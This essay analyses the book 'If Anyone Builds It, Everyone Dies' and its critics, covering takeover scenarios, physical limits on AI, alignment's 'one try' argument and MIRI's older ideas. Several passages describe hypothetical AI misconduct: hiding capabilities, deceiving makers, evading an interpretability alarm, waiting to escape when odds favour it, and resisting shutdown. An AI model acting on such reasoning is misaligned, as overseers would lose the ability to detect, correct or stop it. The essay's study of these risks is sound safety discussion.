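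The story still helps show what their argument depends on. For most of it, Sable is not yet a superintelligence, and it holds off killing everyone because it still needs people to maintain the data centers. The authors also give Sable no rival of similar strength. If there were several comparable AIs with different goals, no single one would have a large advantage in skill over all its opponents.

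Alexander objects to the way Sable gets smarter with more chips. He calls it an unjustified extra assumption that turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. 80,000 Hours' 40-minute AI in Context video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, drops that assumption. Its Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, like a larger version of current models. The plot still works without the special technology, but this doesn't settle whether a real AI could get so far ahead before anyone noticed.

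In the book, Sable solves a few of its mathematics problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

Even an AI with that much mathematical talent might fail at the rest of the plot, because mathematics is about as close to chess as any science gets. A proof needs no materials or deliveries, and other people can check it at a desk.

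### The physical world is not a chessboard

The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that machines could surpass the best humans at nearly everything and could have bad goals. But Kaveh objects that extinction scenarios typically contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh denies that the physical world is like chess, where one can be sure of losing to a smarter opponent without knowing how. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and an attack on every continent at once would need enormous preparations that somebody would notice. Kaveh's main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, but the objection applies equally to the Stockfish argument.

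The engineer George Hotz (2026) once believed Yudkowsky's arguments. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he describes the problems he has since had making hardware at the company comma. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, or a device fails after twenty minutes for no obvious reason. Shipping from China by sea takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months. To a mind 10,000 times faster than a human's, three weeks would feel like 575 years. It could do a great deal of planning in that time, but it would still receive only one boatload of parts.

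An AI would also need someone to do its experiments. *Contra EY*, an older reply to Yudkowsky, points out that until an AI has built its miraculous machines, it has to rely on slow and fallible humans to develop them. Calculation cannot always replace experiments. An exact description of 300 interacting particles, each with two possible states, can require 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Scientists use approximations instead, but they usually learn which ones to trust by comparing them with experiments.

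In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks an AI would need this ability to carry out a full extinction. She thinks AI systems will more likely than not have it within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that they never have it.

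Lee's reasons are mostly practical. Robots break down and need repairs, and human hands are still much better at handling objects. A mine in Chile needs someone in Chile for the 1% of the work that machines can't do. He also suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra replies that chipmakers have a strong financial reason to train AI on exactly that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She believes robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and thinks a superintelligence might skip robots and develop something closer to biology.

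### The authors' reply and the weakest step

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that thinking alone can't achieve physical feats. In one of the book's parables, a god who favors redwood trees tells the god of the apes that no creature can think its way into orbit. The apes' descendants did reach orbit, but they had to build an industry first. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists how long it would take to gain a decisive technological advantage as one of the questions the book addresses.

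Their fullest reply is the supplement's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, which starts with a concession. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse does not make the trip ten times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

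1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is two thirds and s is 10, so the trip becomes 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast, because the hour in the store remains.

The authors answer that an intelligent shopper would try to shorten that last hour. A fast thinker may realize that old data already settle a question, or find a quicker test. It may design a device that works whichever theory is true. It can also run many rough tests at once instead of a single careful one. If each rough test gives the right answer 70% of the time and the tests err independently, the majority verdict of 25 tests will be right about 98% of the time. Running more tests doesn't correct a flaw they all share.

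The authors' historical examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The Human Genome Project improved its methods as it went along, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, but the project still took thirteen of its expected fifteen years. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the 1919 solar eclipse, so careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the eclipse. But cell biology and chip manufacturing can surprise people in many more ways than fundamental physics, which has a few exact laws.

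The history of protein structure prediction supports both sides. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could predict how some proteins fold, and many people thought this absurd. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then did far more than he had suggested, though it is nowhere near superintelligent, and it now saves biologists a great deal of laboratory work. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out by experiment.

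The authors define a superintelligence as having a large and general advantage, so that premise is safe. The weakest step is the assumption that skill decides a contest in the physical world as it does in chess. In Lawfare, Kraus lists whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled. The doubt is greatest for an AI that has to win quickly and in secret. It would have to get difficult technology right with few trials, using suppliers and workers who might become suspicious, while people could still switch it off.

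An AI that could wait would have a much easier time. If companies build robots, power plants and chip factories for it because doing so is profitable, a three-week boat trip hardly matters, and the AI has little to hide. Alexander expects something like this, and Sable gets most of its resources from people who think they are helping themselves. Even Lee, who is skeptical about robots, thinks a self-sufficient AI will probably exist one day. Physical delays are therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but a much weaker reason for Kaveh's "probably ever". They would give people extra years in which the AI still needed them. The comparison with Stockfish can't tell us whether people would use those years to stop it, because a chess player can always see the whole board and people might not see everything the AI is doing.

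## Why the authors think there is only one try

If a superintelligence with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, developers have to get its goals right before it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 10, "A Cursed Problem", that this makes alignment unusually hard for an engineering problem, and in chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", that the people working on it are nowhere near ready.

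### Before and after

The authors divide AI development into a Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and an After, when it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". A reader quotes this definition in the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), a post by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After.

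The supplement's *A Closer Look at Before and After* illustrates the problem with a co-worker named Bob. Someone considering making Bob dictator of a country might first test him as mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can watch Bob and throw him out, and he has no army to send against a parliament. If he behaves well, he may be decent, or he may know that he would lose. The same two explanations could apply to an AI that behaves well in a laboratory.

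A developer could try to trick a weak AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to try. The authors answer that an AI that falls for the trick is less intelligent than one that could really take over. They also think that an AI that has only heard about a weapon is in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Researchers could look inside the AI during such a test and watch for the same internal states later, but they would need a theory of how a mind changes as it becomes a superintelligence, and they couldn't test that theory beforehand either.

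A theory can pass many tests and still fail outside the range they covered. The authors imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, but who will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have a great deal of evidence that they were ready, and only a few small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, to suggest otherwise. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is off by less than 0.01% at 1% of the speed of light, but at 90% the true energy is 3.2 times what the formula gives.

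However, this error grows smoothly with speed. It is already about 0.8% at 10% of the speed of light, so physicists who could send faster and faster test packages would discover it long before the real delivery. The aliens' bargain is deadly because it doesn't allow those intermediate trips. Critics of the book think AI development does allow similar intermediate tests.

Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he compares the problem to a piece of neural-network history. For decades, most networks passed signals between layers through a function called the sigmoid. Its slope is never more than a quarter, so ten layers of it can shrink the training signal to less than a millionth of its size (0.25¹⁰), ignoring the effect of the weights. A much simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better, but researchers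 took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky thinks a textbook from the future would contain equally simple solutions to alignment, but that humanity will have to make its first critical attempt without that textbook.

### Probes, reactors and hackers

The book compares alignment with three kinds of engineering, beginning with space probes. Engineers can test a probe thoroughly on the ground, but they can't go and fix it after launch. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the push of its thrusters in pound-seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, a unit 4.45 times smaller. The mistake was easy to correct, but nobody did so in time.

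Engineers can sometimes repair a probe by radio. In 2024 they got Voyager 1 working again from 15 billion miles away by moving some of its software out of a broken memory chip. Voyager executes any valid command, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to resist correction, which would make alignment harder than spaceflight in this respect.

Barak complains that the book describes accidents in spacecraft and reactors but never mentions the spacecraft that returned safely or the reactors that worked. The complaint is fair, because a list of failures doesn't show how often first attempts fail. The authors acknowledge in the supplement that engineers occasionally get something right the first time, when they have robust tools and strong theories. The comparison with probes therefore supports the claim that if people can't test under real conditions, they need to understand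 very well what they are building.

A nuclear reactor adds a process that feeds on itself. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. Suppose each generation of splits causes 1.001 times as many in the next. About 99.35% of the neutrons from uranium fuel come out almost instantly. If the reaction ran on those alone, with a ten-thousandth of a second per generation, the power would multiply by about 22,000 in one second (1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰). Operators can control a reactor because the other 0.65% come out seconds later, on average, and the reaction can't grow without them. With these late neutrons, the power rises by only one or two percent a second. But once the multiplication factor passes roughly 1.0065, which is less than 1% above the steady level of 1, the instant neutrons are enough to make the reaction run away.

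At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators had pulled out almost all the control rods while preparing a test. As the cooling water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, which raised the power and made more steam. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the rods went back in graphite tips first, which briefly sped up the reaction. Within seconds the power far exceeded what the reactor could withstand.

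Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system is especially dangerous when it is fast, amplifies itself, has narrow margins and behaves in complicated ways. They think a superintelligence would have all of these features. The closest counterpart to the reactor's chain reaction is AI that builds better AI, so the comparison is strongest if that process turns out to be very fast. But they don't want their argument to depend on speed. In the supplement's *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, they answer that this, too, "would very likely be catastrophic". The reactor comparison is a reason to expect less time to react, but it has much less bearing on slow development.

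In computer security, an adversary looks for flaws. Suppose one input in a billion makes a program hand over its passwords. A million random uses would have only a 0.1% chance of hitting that input, so the program would seem safe. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and will keep searching until one works. With AI, the attacker would be the AI itself, looking for whatever its makers forgot to rule out. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms's defense of the book, quotes a summary by the reviewer Peter Wildeford that likens the task to coaching a high schooler to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency on the first try.

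Barak offers Microsoft Windows as a counterexample. It has tens of millions of lines of code, nobody fully understands it, and attackers still find security holes in it, yet people use it and developers can shape it. This is good evidence that people can benefit from a system they only partly understand. But Windows remains usable because Microsoft repairs each hole after someone finds it, and the authors worry about an attack that leaves nobody to make the repair.

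### The charge of alchemy

A strong enough theory could get developers across the gap without a realistic test. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement's *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that alignment has no such theory. They compare its researchers to alchemists in the year 1100 with half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold. None of the plans could work, though with so many it might have seemed that one would. Chemical reactions rearrange only an atom's electrons, while the number of protons in its nucleus makes it lead (82) or gold (79). The alchemists couldn't have known this, so they couldn't tell a promising plan from a hopeless one.

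In *More Was Possible* (2025), a critical review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that real alchemists weren't concerned mainly with grand principles. Their texts were "painfully specific" about procedure, and Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. Her correction shows that the book caricatures alchemists, but it also strengthens the book's argument, because it means that careful laboratory notes were not enough for them to succeed.

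The authors' modern example is the *Titan*, a carbon-fiber submersible in which OceanGate took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic*. When people worried about the hull, OceanGate answered that sensors would detect any weakness. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that it could fail within milliseconds, so monitoring would not be enough. OceanGate fired him. On July 15, 2022, passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognized this as an emergency. A few more deep dives went well, but on June 18, 2023, the *Titan* imploded, killing everyone aboard.

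The authors use the *Titan* to argue that measurements are of little use without a theory of which ones indicate danger. They write that nobody quite understood the technology, but the example is imperfect because they also say outside experts guessed the technical problems in advance. OceanGate's managers could have survived by listening to those experts, even without a mature theory of carbon-fiber hulls.

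The authors think a mature science of alignment would let researchers predict how an AI's goals and thoughts change as it gets smarter, and know which parts of it to monitor and what each signal means. In the discussion of Barak's post, one commenter says he would be encouraged by more modest achievements, such as models almost never failing at safety-related tasks within their abilities, like not deleting a user's code. Ditto if researchers fully understood GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million weights, a few thousand times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. Another commenter warns against aiming for zero failures, because a falling count can look like progress while the underlying problem remains.

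In Chapter 11, the authors apply this criticism to particular plans. Elon Musk has proposed an AI that seeks truth. The authors object that nobody knows how to give an AI that goal, and that one with that goal would still kill everyone. An AI that wanted to know as much as possible could probably learn more by turning the Earth's matter into instruments and computers than by studying people. The first objection also applies to plans to make AI submissive, because they too require giving an AI a chosen goal. Another plan is to have AI solve alignment, but the authors think an AI capable of that would already be too dangerous to trust.

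### An alarm is not a repair

Yudkowsky and Soares have more respect for interpretability, and according to Harms, they have repeatedly praised the people who work on it. But they question what anyone would do with a success. In the supplement's *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they imagine researchers building an alarm that catches some of an AI's deceptive thoughts. When it goes off, the company could stop, or its engineers could retrain the AI until the alarm no longer goes off.

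Suppose an AI has ten ways of thinking about deceiving its makers, and the alarm detects seven of them. If engineers train against the alarm, gradient descent will weaken those seven and leave the other three. The alarm will then be silent, and the remaining deception will be the kind it can't detect. Engineers could avoid this by never training against the alarm, but they would still have an AI with a bad goal and no way to remove that goal. The authors note that nobody can precisely remove only the part of a model that makes things up, and they think removing the deceptive part would be harder still.

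*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* accepts much of this. It holds that deep problems with the tools rule out very confident conclusions, even about models that aren't trying to hide anything, but it recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards. If three safeguards each missed a fifth of bad models, and their errors were unrelated, all three together would miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But an AI clever enough to hide from one safeguard might well hide from the others, which would make the combination much less reliable. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak considers interpretability neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment.

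### Does the gap have to be sharp?

Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets one try depends on a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. If progress is continuous, Collier argues, people will have more than one shot, unless today's systems are so different from a superintelligence that they can teach us nothing about it. Harms replies by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers would have learned a great deal from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one shot, because a miss would kill everyone.

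Harms is right that an irreversible failure doesn't require a sudden jump. The authors also guess that machine intelligence has sharp thresholds, but in the supplement's *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* they write that their arguments "do not hinge upon it". Without a sudden jump, though, having only one try is less alarming, because someone who gets a single attempt after years of practice on something similar may well succeed. The authors' conclusion that humanity would fail therefore depends on the practice being a poor guide to the real attempt.

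Each smarter AI after the first would also be a new chance to fail. If each had an independent 95% chance of being safe, ten in a row would all be safe only about 60% of the time. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak argues that failure need not be final because humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. By the book's definition, an AI that humanity could reliably survive would still belong to Before, so Barak's claim is a reason to doubt that After will come as soon as AI is superhuman.

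Barak also expects the practice to be a good guide. He thinks each generation of models will differ only a little from the last, and that a tendency to pursue hidden goals will show up in increasingly large failures well before any of them could kill everyone. He finds it implausible that AIs would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

A commenter on the post describes how gradual progress could produce a sudden change in behavior. In the example, an AI's chance of taking over grows by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once the chance reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days, so its record gives no sign that it will try on day 23. If its developers could make it overestimate its chances by five points, it would try on day 18, when it was more likely to fail, and they could learn from the attempt. Barak replies that this treats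 the AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. He argues that with many copies and several companies' models in use, some might be detected even if every one correctly calculated whether to escape.

Some of the book's comparisons support the claim that there is only one try better than others. Space probes and Newtonian mechanics are good evidence that real conditions can differ from test conditions in ways that matter, but not that the difference has to appear all at once. Bob and the hacker make a sudden change plausible, because someone with a plan can wait for the right moment. But Bob is a person with ambitions, and a hacker is an adversary by definition. An AI would wait in the same way only if it already had goals that conflict with its makers' goals and could plan well enough to hide them. The engineering comparisons can't establish that, so the claim depends on the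 book's earlier argument about what training makes an AI want.

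## How the book retells older MIRI arguments through parables

Most of the book's argument is older than language models. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a superintelligence, but he soon came to think this was dangerous. In Asterisk, Collier traces his basic story to mailing lists, papers and blogs, mostly from 2005 to 2008, and says it reappears in roughly the first two thirds of the book. The older texts were for people who already enjoyed long arguments about minds and probability. To reach other readers, Yudkowsky and Soares open nearly every chapter with a parable.

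### Any goal at any level of intelligence

One of the older ideas is that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012, because a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes his claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal, and compares the thesis to David Hume's 1739 argument that reason and morality are independent.

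Bostrom's paperclip example predates its name and comes from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. In the popular version, someone orders a machine to make paperclips, but in Bostrom's passage, quoted in Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips*, well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips.

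Andrew Miller, who reviewed the book for the newsletter Changing Lanes, was surprised that it never mentions the paperclips. He supposes that Yudkowsky and Soares left them out because they don't think anyone can give a sophisticated AI a goal at all. The supplement's *Orthogonality* uses tiny titanium cubes instead. A woman who can feed her family only by selling such cubes will work out how to make as many as possible, even if she finds them boring. She does this planning because she needs the money. A different mind could do the same planning and act on it directly, with no further reason. That mind might understand ethics well enough to get full marks in an exam and still keep making cubes.

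The example makes it plausible that such a mind could exist, which is all the authors claim. They write that the thesis doesn't establish how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives a stronger form, in which an agent with a strange goal is no harder to construct than the goal is to compute, but this too is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against concluding that unfriendly AI is likely merely because it is possible.

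Chapter 5 opens with a parable about intelligent birds that evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, so 13 is correct and 9 is not. Two birds discuss whether beings on other worlds would share their values. One thinks those beings would see the point if they thought about it long enough, and the other expects that the question would never interest them.

The parable illustrates the claim that what people find obviously good is a fact about people, so a stranger's intelligence is no reason to expect agreement. It works well because human readers don't share the birds' feeling about stones. In the supplement's continuation, the hopeful bird argues that rich aliens could afford correct nests with a tiny fraction of their wealth. The other bird replies that correct nests are not even a low priority for the aliens.

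The aliens have never met the birds, whereas a language model learns from human writing and human grades. In a closer parable, an alien would grow up reading all of the birds' literature and get a treat for every nest with 13 stones. It might still care only about the treats, but its choice of stones would hardly be random.

This difference matters because of what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude next. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 25 are prime, so aliens who never counted would get ten nests in a row right about once in a million tries (0.25¹⁰). Yudkowsky and Soares use their lottery comparison here too, then write that "similarly" most powerful AIs would not build a future full of happy, free people. The forum discussion *IABIED misc discussion thread* quotes the passage and objects that it proves too much. A narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but that doesn't show people aiming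 at it will miss. One commenter calls the mistake a "random potshot" fallacy.

Language models show the problem with simply counting possibilities. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, yet the model writes sensible sentences because training scored it on exactly that. The book's best reply is its argument that ambiguous ratings leave an AI's motives open, and the bird parable adds nothing to that argument.

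### Resources and fragile values

The idea that most goals lead to the same instrumental goals goes back to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* lists among the founding texts. In writing of that period, an AI typically had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and chose the plan with the highest average number, weighted by probability. If the number is how many paperclips exist, a plan with a 90% chance of making 1,000 paperclips scores 900. The same plan with twice the metal scores 1,800, and letting someone switch the AI off beforehand scores 0. The arithmetic is the same for stamps or cubes, so an AI with almost any such goal has a reason to stay on and collect metal.

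Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a different argument for the same conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* quotes a passage in which they expect an AI to have a huge mix of preferences. Some may be easy to satisfy, like a person's wish for enough oxygen. But at least one is probably open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with "one more gram of matter or one more joule of energy". They compare this to a millionaire, who would probably still accept a billion dollars.

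The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, replies that people with many drives don't act like maximizers. A millionaire would take $20 if someone offered it but wouldn't do just anything to earn it. The reviewer would happily kill every mosquito in the yard, but doesn't use a spray that would do it because it would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

I think the objection identifies a real gap, though a small one. An open-ended preference means that an AI always has a use for more resources, but not that it will sacrifice all its other preferences to get them. People die only if none of those other preferences protects them, either directly or, as with the mosquitoes, by accident. The argument about proxies has to show that none does.

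Yudkowsky argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out part of human values can also easily ruin them. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best experience and repeat it forever. Unless a future inherits human morals in detail, he wrote, it "will contain almost nothing of worth".

How much is lost by omitting one value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter equally, and an AI divides 100 units of resources evenly among nine of them because its goals omit the tenth. The result is worth zero if its worth is the product of the ten amounts, but if its worth is the sum of their square roots, it falls only from 31.6 to 30, a loss of 5%. Yudkowsky's claim requires at least some values to combine by multiplication, and some plausibly do. For example, a future with everything people like but no one conscious to enjoy it might be worth nothing.

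In the 2009 version of the argument, the danger was that programmers would leave something off a list of human values. In the book, the danger is that training produces preferences nobody wrote down, as evolution produced a taste for sweetness. Yudkowsky and Soares rebuilt this argument around trained models more thoroughly than they did the others. The change also helps them deal with the fact that today's language models can describe human values in great detail. This ability makes the old worry about an incomplete list less pressing, but a model can describe a value without acting on it.

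### Self-improvement and the god of the apes

Older MIRI writing relied heavily on the idea of an intelligence explosion, nicknamed "FOOM". Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it at length in 2008, including in Yudkowsky's essays "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff". Yudkowsky expected the process to put one system far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected progress to come from many innovations spread over many competing projects.

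A calculation shows why they could disagree so widely. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement makes it 10% more capable. If each later gain is nine tenths as large as the one before, the AI levels off at about 2.7 times its original ability. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the one before, the AI is more than 130 times as capable after twenty rounds. The idea of self-improvement alone doesn't determine which happens.

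The book still treats an intelligence explosion as possible, but its argument no longer depends on one. It uses a parable to make the more modest claim that intelligence decides who dominates. In the parable, gods compete for control of the Earth, and the god of the apes bets on intelligence. The god of redwoods scoffs at the idea of thinking one's way into orbit.

The story is meant to show that the ability to predict and steer can outweigh every other advantage, and that observers may see no sign of this until late. Because readers know who won, the bet looks wiser than it could have at the time. The story also skips over the delay. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000, so for 96% of that time they were foragers with much the same brains. Some people think farming began when it did because the last ice age ended. Reaching orbit then took thousands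 of years of accumulated knowledge.

So human history is good evidence that intelligence was necessary for reaching orbit, but much weaker evidence that it was enough. An AI would start with humanity's libraries and factories, though, so it wouldn't have to repeat most of the delay. According to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*, the chapter also covers whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence. The parable is even less help with that question, because the climb from apes to humans doesn't show how much room there is above humans.

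### From *AGI Ruin* to the alchemist

The book's closest predecessor is Yudkowsky's 2022 paper *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The paper gives 43 numbered reasons to expect disaster and assumes that readers already accept orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Several of the reasons appear in the book almost unchanged, including the single critical try, the gap between a training target and an AI's goal, and the danger of training against an alarm. The last two are about machine learning, so Yudkowsky had already begun rebuilding the case around trained networks by 2022.

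The book leaves out most of MIRI's technical research. Yudkowsky and Soares worked for years on decision theory, including how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In 2015 they and two colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an AI neither resist being switched off nor try to cause it, and found none that met all their requirements. This research could only be useful to someone able to write down how a mind decides. Engineers who grow a network can't do that, so the omission follows from the book's argument as well as from its intended audience.

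The book's conclusion about what to do is very different from Yudkowsky's earlier one. In *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that humanity can't just "decide not to build AGI", because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He thought someone would have to align an AI well enough for it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The book instead proposes putting the chips under international control, which is an answer to his earlier objection.

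*AGI Ruin* ends with complaints about the field, and chapter 11 turns these into a parable about an alchemist before a king. The alchemist has a plan for turning lead into gold and speaks confidently of grand principles, but nothing he knows about matter could make the plan work.

The parable illustrates the charge that alignment has no mature science, and adds that confidence is no substitute for one. But the king can detect failure more easily than a buyer of AI can. Gold is 1.7 times as dense as lead, so he can check with a set of scales, whereas an AI with bad goals may look exactly like one with good goals. AI developers have also had partial successes, while no alchemist ever made even a little gold. Collier gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's hostile chatbot of 2023. Such behavior was vanishingly rare by September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

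### Collier's charge of incoherence

Collier takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and thinks Yudkowsky's old posts make sense on their own terms, but she finds the book "significantly less coherent". Her main complaint is that the argument still depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp rise from below human ability to far above it, yet the book gives this only two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier objects that it has already spent a good while there.

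She also doubts that the new premises add anything to the argument. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft an AI by hand and still expected it to have alien values, because its values would change suddenly as it improved itself. The book's reason for expecting alien values is that AI is grown. Collier argues that if a takeoff would scramble an AI's values anyway, it hardly matters how the earlier version was made. If the training method does matter, she thinks the authors should say how well current methods work, instead of citing Sydney and leaving out the fixes.

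Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's review by saying that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI and so not a neutral party, wrote the longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. His asteroid comparison makes the same point.

The replies are right that the old and new arguments are compatible. Training could give an AI the wrong goals even if it never improved itself, and self-improvement could then change those goals further. But the replies don't address the complaint about evidence. If a chatbot's threats are evidence of what training produces, so is its ordinary good behavior. It is also fair to be a little suspicious when people replace a premise with nearly its opposite and reach the same conclusion. That is a reason to check the new premise closely, though it isn't evidence that the premise is false.

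### Style and persuasion

Reviewers disagreed sharply about the writing. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Tom Whipple of The Times found it compelling, readable and at times like a thriller. He could see no way to avoid the outcome it describes. Stephen Marche, who reviewed it for The New York Times, was reminded of a Scientology manual and felt as if he were trapped with irritating students trying mushrooms for the first time. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it was "tendentious and rambling" and lacked an evidence-based scientific case. Publishers Weekly called it an "urgent clarion call" but thought some of the parables worked less well than others and noted that it presents few opposing views.

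Some reviewers enjoyed the book without accepting its argument. Ian Leslie of The Observer thought it was "a lot of fun" but was not convinced that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it extremely readable but fatally flawed. People who already worried about AI were divided over the writing. The AI newsletter Transformer wanted the book to be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read, while *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the writing throughout.

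Miller objects to the book's tone. He points out that the authors want governments to treat AI as seriously as nuclear war, yet they describe a nuclear holocaust as "a bad day". He thinks such jokes will put off the officials they need. One of his readers was less sure, given how much time politicians spend on Twitter.

A more serious objection is that the parables take the place of evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that an extended metaphor is hard to answer because its premises are never stated. The three have a stake in the debate, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They estimate that chapter 4 spends about 800 words on two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 on the invented chatbot Mink, with almost no research on real models. They also quote a comparison from the supplement in which captive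 dragons grow up, nod to one another and roast their keepers, however slowly they grew. They reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* raises the related difficulty that readers can't tell from an analogy how far to take it. The reviewer thought the book was best when it used facts, such as the odd behavior of language models given the token "SolidGoldMagikarp". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* defends the parables as written for lay readers, who can follow the printed QR codes to more technical versions. That seems a good defense of using parables to explain a claim, but it doesn't help when a parable, like the one about the birds, is also meant to show that the claim is likely.

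Both of these reviewers came away more worried about extinction than before, but neither was convinced. The known evidence of the book's effect on opinion consists of anecdotes like these, from people who chose to read it and write about it. I know of no survey or experiment that measured readers' views before and after. In *IABIED misc discussion thread*, a reader who already agreed with the authors doubted that the story of Sable would move a skeptic and asked whether anyone had evidence that it did. The same reader had preordered the book because Yudkowsky said preorders might get it onto the bestseller list, so its sales aren't a reliable measure of persuasion either.

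## The view that gradual development can make AI safe

Some of the book's best-informed critics agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, and that companies are trying to build one before anyone knows how to align it. But they don't accept that extinction would be nearly certain. They argue that developers will build many systems between today's chatbots and a superintelligence, and that they can learn from all of these systems and get help from some.

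### Critics who share the alarm

The philosopher Will MacAskill posted a short, mostly negative review of the book on X in September 2025. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bensinger took MacAskill to be asking governments to sit back and let companies race. MacAskill denied this in the discussion under the reply, and Bensinger later apologized for the misreading. MacAskill calls the current situation crazy and wants society to have the option of slowing AI down. He considers the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, perhaps 1% to 40%, and has put his own estimate at 1% to 10%. He favors a "kitchen sink" approach of trying many technical and political measures that each help a little.

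In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%. People who share his view try to keep AI companies honest, support the more responsible ones and study how AIs form goals. They expect to decide on stronger measures once AI is closer to being dangerous and the threat is easier to understand. Alexander says MIRI considers this approach as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

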